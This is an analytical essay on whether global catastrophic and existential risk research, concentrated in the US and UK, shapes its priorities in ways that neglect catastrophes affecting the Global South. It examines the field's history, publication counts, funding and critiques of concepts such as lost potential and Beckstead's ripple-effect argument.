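# Whose catastrophes count in global catastrophic risk prioritization

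## The field of global catastrophic risk and the question about its geography

Global catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could kill a significant share of humanity or do comparable damage to well-being worldwide. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence that people can no longer control. Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes disasters humanity could recover from. They add that no definition of either term is generally accepted.

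The researchers, institutes and funders who work explicitly on these risks (the risk field) are few, and most of them are in the United States and the United Kingdom. Critics, including some in the field, think this geography has shaped which threats researchers study, how large a disaster must be to qualify, and which AI failures they treat as catastrophic. The question has some practical importance because governments and international bodies have begun to draw on the field. The United States passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review to help them decide which hazards could become catastrophic.

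### How the field took shape

Scientists worried about the end of humanity well before it became a field of study. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled the "nuclear winter" that smoke from burning cities could cause. Alarm about the environment grew over the same period. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by two of its members, Beard and Torres (2024) note that some of the earliest books on environmental collapse mixed real concern about soil and pollution with racial prejudice and a colonial interest in the survival of "the West".

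Some date the start of the field to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Existential Risks*. Earlier writers had mostly studied one threat at a time. Bostrom grouped these threats into one class, existential risks, which he defined by outcome. An existential risk is one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks along two dimensions, how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Probability is a third dimension added to these two.

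| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom wrote only about risks that are both global and terminal, and later critics return to the consequences of that boundary. It excludes a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humankind as a whole would recover, although the war might be terminal for the cities attacked. It also excludes the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. Bostrom wrote that, for the long-term fate of the species, such events are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", but he added that calling them "endurable" did not mean they were acceptable or minor.

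The same paper contains an early ranking of ways intelligent life could die out suddenly. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. Runaway global warming came eleventh. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

The broader term came into use six years later with Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection in which 25 experts covered threats from natural disasters and nuclear war to totalitarianism and general artificial intelligence. Its definition, a risk that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", became the most widely cited one and is perhaps also the vaguest, according to Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. The organizers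 of an accompanying conference in Oxford gave two reasons for treating such different dangers as one field on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* web page. The first was that some share a mechanism, since an asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and change the climate. The second made prioritization part of the field's purpose from the start: attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so somebody has to compare the risks and decide which to deal with first.

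The Future of Humanity Institute, which organized that conference, was for two decades the best-known institution in the field. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 with money from the technology writer James Martin. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, describes its finances in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on work they thought less relevant because a grant would pay for it. One early project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Up to 2016 the Oxford Martin School supplied 60 per cent of the institute's funding, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied 20 per cent each. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. It is an American grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement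 that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Sandberg writes that unrestricted money let the staff expand in the directions they thought would make the most difference.

By then AI was one of those directions. Bostrom had begun a general book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that helped bring in much of the later funding. The Future of Humanity Institute grew to about 40 staff shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. From 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. This is the institute's side of the dispute, and Sandberg concedes that his own longer account is neither complete nor unbiased.

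Other organizations had formed by then. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute started in the United States in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge around 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, which made grants for AI safety research, in 2014. Effective altruist donors supported several of the newer centres and some of the older ones, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and which later changed its name. The think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, newer than most, works on Latin American perspectives.

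Beard and Torres divide this history into three waves, which overlap and share many of the same people. The first, which began with Bostrom's paper, was transhumanist. Its members thought humanity should use technology to move beyond its biological limits, and they most feared anything that might prevent a vast and transformed future. From about 2009, effective altruists brought in money, a habit of assigning probabilities, and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The most recent wave is interdisciplinary. Its members come from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy as well as philosophy. They share no single ethical theory, and they study what makes societies fragile as well as what might strike them. Beard and Torres count themselves among this last group, which may affect how they describe the limits of the others.

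### What the criticism claims

Near the end of their history of the field, Beard and Torres write that it is overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, and that its members cluster at a few wealthy universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Scandinavia. As a result, they say, some issues have gained attention and others have lost it. They include themselves in much of this description.

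The criticism is plausible, but it holds only if three claims are true, and each needs its own proof. The first and simplest is that the field is concentrated in a few wealthy countries. The second is that researchers choose different threats, thresholds and AI failures because of where they are. The third is that these choices leave out catastrophes that matter to people elsewhere.

Researchers can be concentrated in a few places without this influencing what they study. Malaria kills mainly young children in Africa, yet scientists in London, Liverpool and Seattle have spent careers on it. Counting where researchers live therefore cannot show what they would have studied had they lived in Nairobi or Dhaka. Showing that would require comparing people in different places who have similar training but answer a similar question differently.

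Location can also influence which risks researchers study without causing them to neglect others. Suppose researchers in California and London study loss of control, the kind of AI failure in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions, partly because the leading AI companies are nearby. A system that nobody could stop would be as dangerous to people in Lagos as to people in London, so people in Lagos would have no reason to object to the subject, though they might still object to what the same researchers had left undone.

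The omission of a subject also doesn't show why it was omitted. A philosopher in Dhaka who accepted Bostrom's definition would exclude regional famines, just as one in Oxford would. And a subject missing from the risk field's journals may be handled well elsewhere, at a drought agency or a ministry of health, in which case its absence from the journals does little harm.

### Rival explanations

Several things other than location could produce the field's list of priorities, and a fair test has to give each of them a chance.

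The most obvious consideration is the size of the worst case. If the aim is to prevent extinction, threats that could cause it go first, wherever the person ranking them lives. Counting future people makes the case for this priority much stronger. Beard and Torres cite Sagan's estimate that some 500 trillion people could yet live if humanity lasts another ten million years. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 500 million lives in expectation, more than any famine or flood in history has killed. Many philosophers reject the premise that possible people count equally with living ones, but someone who accepts it will get the same ranking in any country.

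The field may also have chosen its subjects because others neglected them. Effective altruists compare causes by how important they are, how tractable, and how few people already work on them, so a dangerous problem with a large budget can rank below a less likely one with almost none. Beard and Torres say that many longtermists chose AI safety because they thought their money would go further there than in nuclear security or climate change, not necessarily because they thought AI was the most likely route to catastrophe. Sandberg reports a similar rule at Oxford, where the staff left many worthy topics to others and looked for places where their own work would add most. If this explanation is right, large institutions elsewhere should already be looking after most of the subjects missing from the field's list, which can be checked.

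The founders' disciplines may matter more than where they worked. The Future of Humanity Institute drew its staff from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Jehn and colleagues attribute the close ties between the field's founding texts and its AI literature to many early scholars' existing interest in advanced AI, and note that some had direct connections to transhumanism. Hydrologists and epidemiologists at Oxford would presumably have started with a different list of risks.

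According to Sandberg, researchers adapted their work to the available grants when money was short and followed their own judgement once a sympathetic foundation funded them. Either way, a small number of donors could account for a good part of what the field studies, and their convictions may differ from those prevailing in their countries.

These explanations do not exclude location, which makes the argument hard to settle. Oxford philosophy and Silicon Valley philanthropy are products of particular places, so a critic can reply that geography influences priorities through disciplines and donors. The reply has some force, but the right remedy depends on what drives the choices. Hiring researchers from more countries, while giving them the same training and paying them from the same sources, would change priorities very little if training and money drive the choices. It could change them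 a good deal if living with different dangers affects how people judge those dangers.

### What "Global South" means

The field is said to overlook the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific. The term refers to wealth and power more than latitude, so it excludes Australia and includes India, which lies entirely north of the equator.

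Nobody speaks for all of the Global South. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, unlike most of their neighbours. Brazil is a huge food exporter, while Egypt buys much of its wheat abroad, so a global harvest failure would affect them quite differently. Rising seas threaten the existence of some Pacific atoll states, and several oil producers depend on the fuels that drive the warming. A government's priorities may also have little in common with those of its poorest citizens or of the researchers at its universities. So a survey in Brazil is evidence about Brazil, and a think tank with a Latin American outlook cannot represent Bangladesh. When a source allows, it is better to name the country or region.

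Publication counts help show whether the field is geographically concentrated. Conceptual arguments, the wording of thresholds, risk rankings by experts and the public, and studies of AI research are relevant mainly to whether location influences the field's priorities. Disaster records, simulations of where people would die, and agendas written in the Global South help show what those priorities leave out.

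## Counting who publishes on catastrophic risk, and on what

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60 per cent of publications on global catastrophic and existential risk according to Jehn and colleagues, and 64.8 per cent according to Sundaram and Mani. The two counts used different databases but are not wholly independent, because Sundaram worked on both and both searches began with the same two English phrases. Even so, no plausible correction would make the field evenly spread across countries. The dominance of a few wealthy countries is the easiest part of the criticism to establish.

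### Where the authors work

In an analysis they describe as crude, Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus, a commercial index of academic publications, and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". They then looked at the countries where the documents' authors worked.

| Where authors work | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 64.8% |
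| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
| Africa | 1.1% |

The rows add up to 111.7 per cent, even without Canada, Australia, China or Japan, because Scopus credits a publication to every country in which one of its authors works. An article by three people in Cambridge, Stockholm and Nairobi adds one publication to each of the British, Swedish and Kenyan totals. The shares therefore measure how often a region's researchers take part, which can differ a good deal from how much of the work they do. An article with ten authors, only one of them in Africa, counts as much towards Africa's share as an article that a team in Nairobi wrote alone.

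The same rule affects the top row. If Sundaram and Mani added separate totals for the United States and Britain, they counted an article with authors in both Oxford and Berkeley twice, and the share of articles with at least one American or British author is somewhat lower than 64.8 per cent. At the bottom of the table, Africa, with almost a fifth of the world's people, accounts for 1.1 per cent of fewer than 600 documents, or about six.

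Jehn and colleagues used a larger collection and also found substantial contributions from Germany, Australia and Canada. The vast majority of the authors in that collection work in OECD countries. OECD members are mostly rich, but they include Mexico, Colombia and Turkey, so membership only roughly matches the division between the Global North and the Global South.

The Global North's dominance of catastrophic risk research is probably not very unusual. *Where is the "Global South" located in scientific research?* examines around 17,000 Scopus articles from 1994 to 2024, in a literature that one might expect the South to lead. There too, the authors and funding come mainly from institutions in the Global North, particularly the United States, although South Africa, India, China and Brazil are contributing more. Wealthy universities produce most research in most fields, so the imbalance needs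 no explanation specific to the study of catastrophe, though researchers who claim to speak about all of humanity may have a special duty to do better than average.

### What they write about

To find out what the literature covers, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, in July 2024 and downloaded all 3,437 documents that mentioned either term. They sorted these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap.

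Suppose one paper is about farming after a nuclear war, another about farming after a huge volcanic eruption, and a third about superintelligent machines. All three cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, which is cited by 200 documents in the collection. The two farming papers also cite a crop model that only four documents cite. Each shared reference counts as one divided by the number of documents in the collection that cite it, so a few famous works don't create strong links between most papers. The link between the farming papers is then 1/4 + 1/200 = 0.255, while the link between either of them and the AI paper is 1/200 = 0.005. Because the first link is 51 times as strong, a clustering program, which finds groups with unusually strong links inside them, would probably put the farming papers together and the AI paper elsewhere.

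Roughly half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to join the main network. Jehn and colleagues looked through these by hand and discussed the important ones separately. They also read titles and abstracts in each cluster and dropped the clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant, for example where "existential risk" meant an illness that threatened one person. Ten clusters remained, with 1,105 documents. Six cover specific topics: AI, pandemics, climate change, new biotechnology, feeding people after a global disaster, and transhumanism. The other four are more general and cover the field's founding ideas, governance, risk management, and how people reason about risks.

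AI is the largest cluster, with about a quarter of publications in a typical year, and essentially all the other clusters discuss it at least in part. This measures attention to AI more than fear of it, because the AI cluster includes papers on near-term social harms and the moral status of digital minds, as well as papers arguing that the danger is overstated.

Climate change is a close second, which is evidence against any version of the criticism in which technologists have simply crowded out the concerns of poorer countries. But the clusters include many people who use the field's vocabulary without belonging to it. Most papers in the pandemics cluster, for instance, use "existential risk" to mean something very dangerous rather than in Bostrom's sense. The researchers and institutes that work explicitly on these risks may therefore have narrower interests than the ten clusters suggest.

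The literature on catastrophic risk grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and its range of topics widened. Before 2010, papers on foundations and governance made up a large part of it. Work on food security after a global disaster began to cluster around 2015, and each topic's share of the literature has stayed fairly steady since then.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scientists have studied it for about as long as human-made climate change. By contrast, Jehn and colleagues cite Boyd and Wilson's search of the UN's digital library, where 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. Ecosystem collapse and asteroid impacts are also largely missing from the clusters.

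These counts miss some research on these dangers. Nuclear specialists had their own literature decades before anyone coined "global catastrophic risk", and they mostly cite one another, so a method that groups papers by shared references will leave them out. Jehn and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with ecosystem collapse. They also suspect that research on dangers that became prominent only in the last two decades, like AI, is more likely to use the field's terms. The field may have taken up dangers that others had neglected, or the difference may be only one of vocabulary. The pattern fits both explanations equally well, and the counts cannot distinguish between them.

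The reason for the attention to AI is also in dispute. Jehn and colleagues trace it to the field's early years under its present name. An anonymous referee of their paper objected that Bostrom's 2002 article had only one paragraph on AI and the 2008 collection only one chapter, and that the emphasis came later, as people studied the subject more. In the published version, Jehn and colleagues concede that the 2002 article mentioned AI only in passing, but maintain that much of the early work gave it major attention. The timing matters for the argument about geography. The founders' training and interests would be the natural explanation for an emphasis present from the start, while explaining a later one requires looking at what changed, including the arrival of large donors and the progress of AI itself.

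### Whether the subject varies with the country

The criticism holds only if the two sets of figures are linked, meaning that researchers in Oxford and San Francisco choose AI more often than comparable researchers in São Paulo or Delhi. The published discussion of these counts does not establish whether they do.

In the text of their article, Jehn and colleagues compare topics by authors' gender but describe geography only for the literature as a whole. Men make up about 75 per cent of authors overall and around 85 per cent in the food security cluster, while the pandemics and biotechnology clusters are close to parity. Differences between the disciplines contributing to each cluster probably explain most of this variation.

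Jehn and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can attempt the same comparison by country, but there would be too few papers. If 5 per cent of the 1,105 documents came from outside the OECD, that would be 55 documents, or five or six per cluster, and one productive researcher in Brazil could change the result. A few people already have this kind of influence in the field as a whole. Most of the food security papers come from a small group of authors, so a table of topics by country would partly reflect where those authors live.

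A more informative comparison would use countries with plenty of papers, such as Germany, Australia, Canada and the United States, and compare researchers within the same field, such as philosophy or climate science. If their topics still differed by country, that would suggest location influences what researchers study. If they did not, researchers in much poorer countries might still choose different topics.

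Researchers' circumstances may affect which risks they study. Boyd and Wilson, who work in New Zealand, have written repeatedly on how island nations, mainly New Zealand, would fare if smoke or ash blocked the sun. In 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the number of new papers rose in the pandemics cluster and fell or stayed flat in all the others. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched subjects. People evidently turn to a danger when they are living through it, and those dangers differ from country to country. This evidence is suggestive at best, since New Zealand is rich and the pandemic reached everyone.

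Research on bias in AI systems, a neighbouring field, offers better evidence. *Whose fairness? (2026)* compares authors' countries with their topics. The United States dominates that field too, with 1,145 authors on 389 papers, while South Asia, Africa and Latin America contribute little. Topics differ by country. Chinese authors account for 4.0 per cent of contributions on health and clinical AI but 1.5 per cent on general questions of fairness. The study's inference is that Chinese research leans towards technical work and generative AI.

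The pattern that critics of the risk field assume does occur in at least one similar literature, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The clearest contrast involves China, which has a large AI industry and its own research funding. That contrast could as easily reflect what Chinese laboratories and grant-makers want as how Chinese researchers see the world. The study has much less data on Africa or South Asia, for the same reason that the risk field does.

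### What the searches miss

Both counts depend on English phrases. Someone who writes about *riesgos catastróficos globales* in Spanish, or about the same dangers in Chinese or Portuguese, will appear only if an English title, abstract or text contains one of those phrases. The counts can also miss work in English that uses different terms. For example, Kyoto University has a graduate school of "human survivability", and a paper from there that used only that term would not turn up.

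The search also misses plenty of relevant research from rich countries for the same reason. Jehn and colleagues cite their own study of seaweed as food after a nuclear war, which never mentions global catastrophic risk. They also name simulations of nuclear winter and a University of Helsinki programme on food shocks. A broader search would therefore add many American and European papers along with any from Dhaka or Nairobi, and the percentages could move in either direction.

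Journal counts leave out grey literature, so they probably understate how much of the field's effort goes into AI. Much technical work on AI safety appears on the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, and only a small fraction of it reaches journals. Other ideas circulate on the Effective Altruism Forum or, as Sundaram and Mani note from experience, in Google Documents that colleagues pass around. Journal counts may well understate the American and British share of the field's work too, because these channels grew up around communities in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area.

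Bibliographic coupling introduces a less obvious bias because it identifies a field by the works its members cite in common. A Bangladeshi researcher who wrote about the end of a coastal society and cited South Asian disaster research would share few references with people who cite Bostrom, and could be left out of the main network before anyone read the paper. The manual screening then applied the field's own definition. Jehn and colleagues treat the use of "existential risk" for anything smaller than humanity as a source of false positives, which is reasonable for mapping the field. But critics dispute, among other things, whether a threat to one nation's existence should count, and a map made this way cannot settle that question.

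The groupings also rest on judgement. A referee of Jehn and colleagues' paper found the methods solid but thought another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. This matters less for the largest findings, such as the prominence of AI, than for the precise boundaries of clusters such as the one on how people reason about risk.

Databases record where an author's institution is, so a Nigerian epidemiologist at Cambridge counts as British and a British economist in Nairobi counts as Kenyan. *Geodiversity of Research (2023)*, which compares the countries named in papers on hunger with the countries where the authors work, found declining participation by local authors where hunger is most severe. It also warns that authors from outside the country under study often do not live in safe, wealthy places, and that some papers name a country without being about it. If critics are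 right that experience of a danger affects how people judge it, an author's biography matters more than their current address, and neither count of the risk field records biography.

### Institutes and money

Institutions are also unevenly spread, though a little less so than Sundaram and Mani suggest. They write that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on global catastrophic or existential risk, but their appendix lists four university institutes mainly dedicated to the subject, at Cambridge, Oxford, Kyoto and Peking. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has closed, so two of the remaining three are in Asia.

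The statement is closer to true for Africa, but it is still too absolute. The ILINA Program in Nairobi supports African researchers who work on risks from advanced AI. Whether it counts as an institution for catastrophic risk as a whole depends on how broadly one defines the category. The appendix also includes the African Centre for Disaster Studies, which studies disasters in general.

The United States is more prominent among institutions that study existential risk alongside other subjects. Sundaram and Mani put 14 university centres in this group, of which 11 are American and the others are in Stockholm, Copenhagen and Hamburg. Counting institutions also doesn't measure their size or output. According to Jehn and colleagues, many of the most prolific authors belong to four organizations: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre, the former Oxford institute, and the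 Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The main conferences take place almost exclusively in Britain and the United States. Someone in Accra who wanted to enter the field would have few colleagues nearby, and travelling to meet the others would be expensive.

Less information is available about funding, and it covers what donors fund more than where they spend the money. In a comment on an online summary of the review by Jehn and colleagues, Jehn wrote that a large part of catastrophic risk funding now goes to AI, that other organizations are running out of money, and that ALLFED was cutting many of its programmes. Jehn called the paper "a bit like a requiem to the field" and urged Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another American funder, to support more work outside AI. Jehn has an interest in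 the matter, having worked with ALLFED, and Open Philanthropy funded the review.

If Jehn is right, the mix of topics has shifted further towards AI since the July 2024 search without researchers moving between countries, because a few donors changed their minds about what was urgent. This is evidence that funders influence which topics researchers publish on, and a reason to be cautious about inferring a country's outlook from those topics.

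## Arguments that the field's concepts favour rich countries

Several critics argue that terms such as "existential risk" and "humanity's potential" make some people's catastrophes count for less before anyone has looked at any data. They examine the concepts themselves because counting authors and topics can't show whether the field's ideas are fair. Where researchers work doesn't determine how their concepts treat different countries, and a researcher in Lagos can use one that undervalues Nigerian lives.

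One way to test whether a concept favours rich countries is to check whether it gives priority to a disaster in rich countries over one in poor countries that kills the same number of people in the same way. That priority may be justified, as when a government vaccinates nurses first because they protect other people, but anyone who defends it has to give the reason. A concept that treats the two disasters alike may still rest on values that many people reject, but that is a separate objection, which people in rich countries can also make.

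### Defining catastrophe by lost potential

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that the field defines existential risk by values that few people share. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the time, so they were criticizing their own field. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. It can also destroy humanity's "potential", and nobody can tell whether that has happened without some idea of what a good future would be.
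2. The field's most influential texts take their idea of a good future from transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians think the best world is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so adding happy people improves it.
3. Few people hold this combination of views.
4. A policy based on the definition would therefore apply a small group's values to everyone.

Bostrom's later work supports the first two steps. In 2013 he counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, and he described maturity in terms of "economic productivity and control over nature". Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition oddly puts a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years, without much new technology, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

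This definition can also treat rich and poor countries differently. Suppose a war destroys the main industrial countries, and the survivors elsewhere farm peacefully for a million years without rebuilding heavy industry. Now suppose instead that a famine kills the same number of people in countries with little industry, while technological progress continues elsewhere. Only the war would be an existential catastrophe. Each death counts the same, but the war also ends a kind of society on which the definition places enormous value. This favours industrial countries, including China, more than the West as such.

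Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, tried to avoid the problem in *The Precipice* (2020) by leaving "potential" open. He suggested that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what to do with its future. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield (2021) accepts many objections to Bostrom's early writing but thinks Ord's approach answers much of the criticism. He writes that if people decided after the Long Reflection never to leave Earth or alter their bodies, longtermists could regard that as one way of using humanity's potential.

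In the revised version of *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp object that people would have to know what threatens their potential before they had done the reflection that is supposed to define it. They also note that Ord treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, which already assumes something about which futures are good. Ord can partly answer this, because people can want to keep many futures open without knowing which is best, and people without farms or factories could not deflect an asteroid. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that almost nobody would choose some outcomes, including extinction.

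Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share the field's values is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent were men and the median age was between 30 and 33. The second survey shows who joined a transhumanist organization but is little help in estimating how many other people would accept its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the case for putting the far future first holds on a much broader set of moral views than total utilitarianism, though Cremer and Kemp consider the non-utilitarian case weak so far.

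Neither survey compares rich countries with poor ones. The evidence suggests a gap between a small intellectual movement and everyone else, wherever they live. A farmer in Iowa may find the prospect of simulated posthumans as strange as a farmer in Bihar does, while an engineer in Bangalore may like the idea.

Cremer and Kemp agree that an idea's origin doesn't make it false. They object to letting one group make decisions while nobody knows which moral theory is right, and they give examples of the field's growing influence, including references to existential risk in a report by the UN Secretary-General. Belfield answers that future generations have no vote and cannot affect us, so a decision by the living alone would also leave out most of the people concerned. This is a difficulty for any democratic approach, but it doesn't give a few researchers at wealthy universities the authority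 to speak for the unborn. The critics may not represent most people either. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on Torres's criticism observed that hostility to economic growth and the conquest of nature is a minority view that is more common among academics.

Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. Separating them would also show how much the disputed values affect the field's list of dangers. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that could kill everyone would stay on the list. Technological stagnation would come off, but few people in the field work on it. So the disputed values probably change the list less than the criticism implies.

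The field's concepts may matter more when people choose remedies. Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he assumes technological progress must continue. People who regard permanent stagnation as a catastrophe have more reason to fear a long halt than people who fear only extinction.

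### Lives saved in rich and poor countries

The clearest case of a concept that ranks lives by country comes from one paragraph in Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that humanity's general path over millions or even trillions of years matters more than anything else, and in the opening chapter he considers what this would mean for ordinary good deeds.

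Beckstead starts with the example of curing a child's blindness. The child has a better life, the parents gain free time, and the school spends less on special help. These people then affect others, who affect others in turn. If such "ripple effects" last long enough, their total could exceed the benefit to the child. Beckstead adds that rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. He tentatively concludes that, "other things being equal", saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important than saving a ...".

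Torres, Beard's co-author on the history of the field, attacked this passage in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs. Torres argues that many poor countries are poor because of colonialism and exploitation, so treating their citizens' lower productivity as a reason to save them last would harm the victims of that injustice again. Torres also says that this implication supports white supremacy as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley uses the term, to describe systems that preserve white people's advantages whether or not anyone holds racist beliefs. In a comment below Belfield's reply, a co-director of the Cambridge centre objected that most people understand the term very differently and that the charge is extremely serious even in the academic sense.

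*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fuller defence. It notes that Beckstead was discussing a life's effects on other people and thought the lives themselves equally valuable. It also stresses that his claim applies only when other things are equal, which they are not, because donations go much further in poor countries. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, a donor should choose the rich country only when each life saved there does more than 200 times as much good, including ripple effects. Nothing in Beckstead's paragraph suggests a difference that large.

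His conduct fits this reading. He joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, when it dealt only with global poverty. According to the *Response*, he gave thousands of dollars to poverty programmes as a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year. This is good evidence against the suspicion that he cared less about poor people, but it doesn't show that his argument was sound.

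The passage is a conditional claim, not advice to donors, but the condition is sometimes nearly met. If an antiviral drug were scarce during a pandemic, and each dose cost the same and worked equally well everywhere, Beckstead's reasoning would favour sending it to rich countries first. Someone who finds this unacceptable would probably appeal to fairness or the history of colonialism. Beckstead explicitly leaves justice and special obligations aside, and he doesn't deny that they might outweigh the ripple effects.

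Beckstead's reasoning also has an internal gap. He distinguishes between speeding up development, which brings the same future sooner, and changing the trajectory, which leads to a different future. His thesis is that the trajectory matters most. Innovation and productivity seem mainly to be reasons to expect faster development, and he gives no argument in the passage that saving a life in a rich country is more likely to improve the trajectory. Much of the field believes that new technology causes most extinction risk, and rich countries develop much of that technology, so saving lives there could even make the trajectory worse. Beckstead says that he does not address such empirical questions at any length.

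This claim is biased in the sense used in the comparison between two disasters, because it makes present wealth a reason to value some lives more for their effects. However, longtermists can reject it without giving up longtermism, by doubting that economic productivity is a good guide to how someone will affect the next million years.

Their basic moral premise is impartial. Hayden Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* starts from the idea that race, sex, nationality and date of birth make no difference to the value of a life. Many effective altruists gave to global health for this reason, which is a serious answer to the charge that impartial ethics serves the rich. The *Response* reports that Giving What We Can's members have donated more than $240 million, mostly to charities working in lower-income countries.

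The same premise can move money away from poor countries once it covers people who have not been born. In a 2020 interview that Torres quotes, Greaves said that there was a clear place for transfers from the affluent West to the global poor, but that "longtermist thought suggests that something else may be better still". The intended beneficiaries are future people everywhere, but shifting donations to the far future would harm a family in Malawi, which may depend on donated mosquito nets, much more than a family in Oxford, which has a national health service that doesn't rely on those donations.

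### Ripples and the last one per cent

The case for putting extinction above every smaller disaster rests on another argument, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

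In a world of eight billion people, the war that kills 99 per cent causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1 per cent adds 80 million. Suppose those 80 million would have recovered and humanity would have gone on to have the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's estimate. If losing a future life is as bad as losing a present one, the step from 99 to 100 per cent is about 63,000 times as bad as the step from peace to 99 per cent.

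The same arithmetic makes even the largest national disasters look small, including a hypothetical one that killed everyone in Bangladesh, about 170 million people. Bostrom made a similar comparison when he called the worst disasters in history "mere ripples".

The calculation doesn't favour rich countries, since it gives the same result for 170 million Europeans. Bostrom's list of ripples includes both world wars and the Black Death, which killed huge numbers of people in what are now some of the world's richest countries. Extinction would not spare any country. Treating countries equally could still have unequal effects. People in Dhaka may have less reason than people in London to accept the ranking if they face regional disasters more often or get less help when these happen.

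Parfit's ranking depends heavily on how much possible people count. On a person-affecting view, failing to create someone harms nobody, because nobody exists to miss out. If only the people alive at the time count, going from peace to a war that kills 99 per cent of them is 99 times as bad as going from that war to one that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future lives. Beckstead argues against person-affecting views in a chapter of his thesis. The dispute is about values, and neither side represents a particular part of the world.

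Bostrom also wrote in this remark that past disasters had not determined the long-term fate of the species, which is hard to know. Beckstead describes the rise of Christianity and the writing of the US Constitution as events that could easily have gone otherwise and whose effects have lasted. The conquest of the Americas seems at least as good an example. It destroyed entire societies, moved millions of people between continents and helped decide which countries later became powerful. A disaster can change humanity's long-term course without causing extinction, so the label "ripple" may be wrong even for someone who cares only about the far future.

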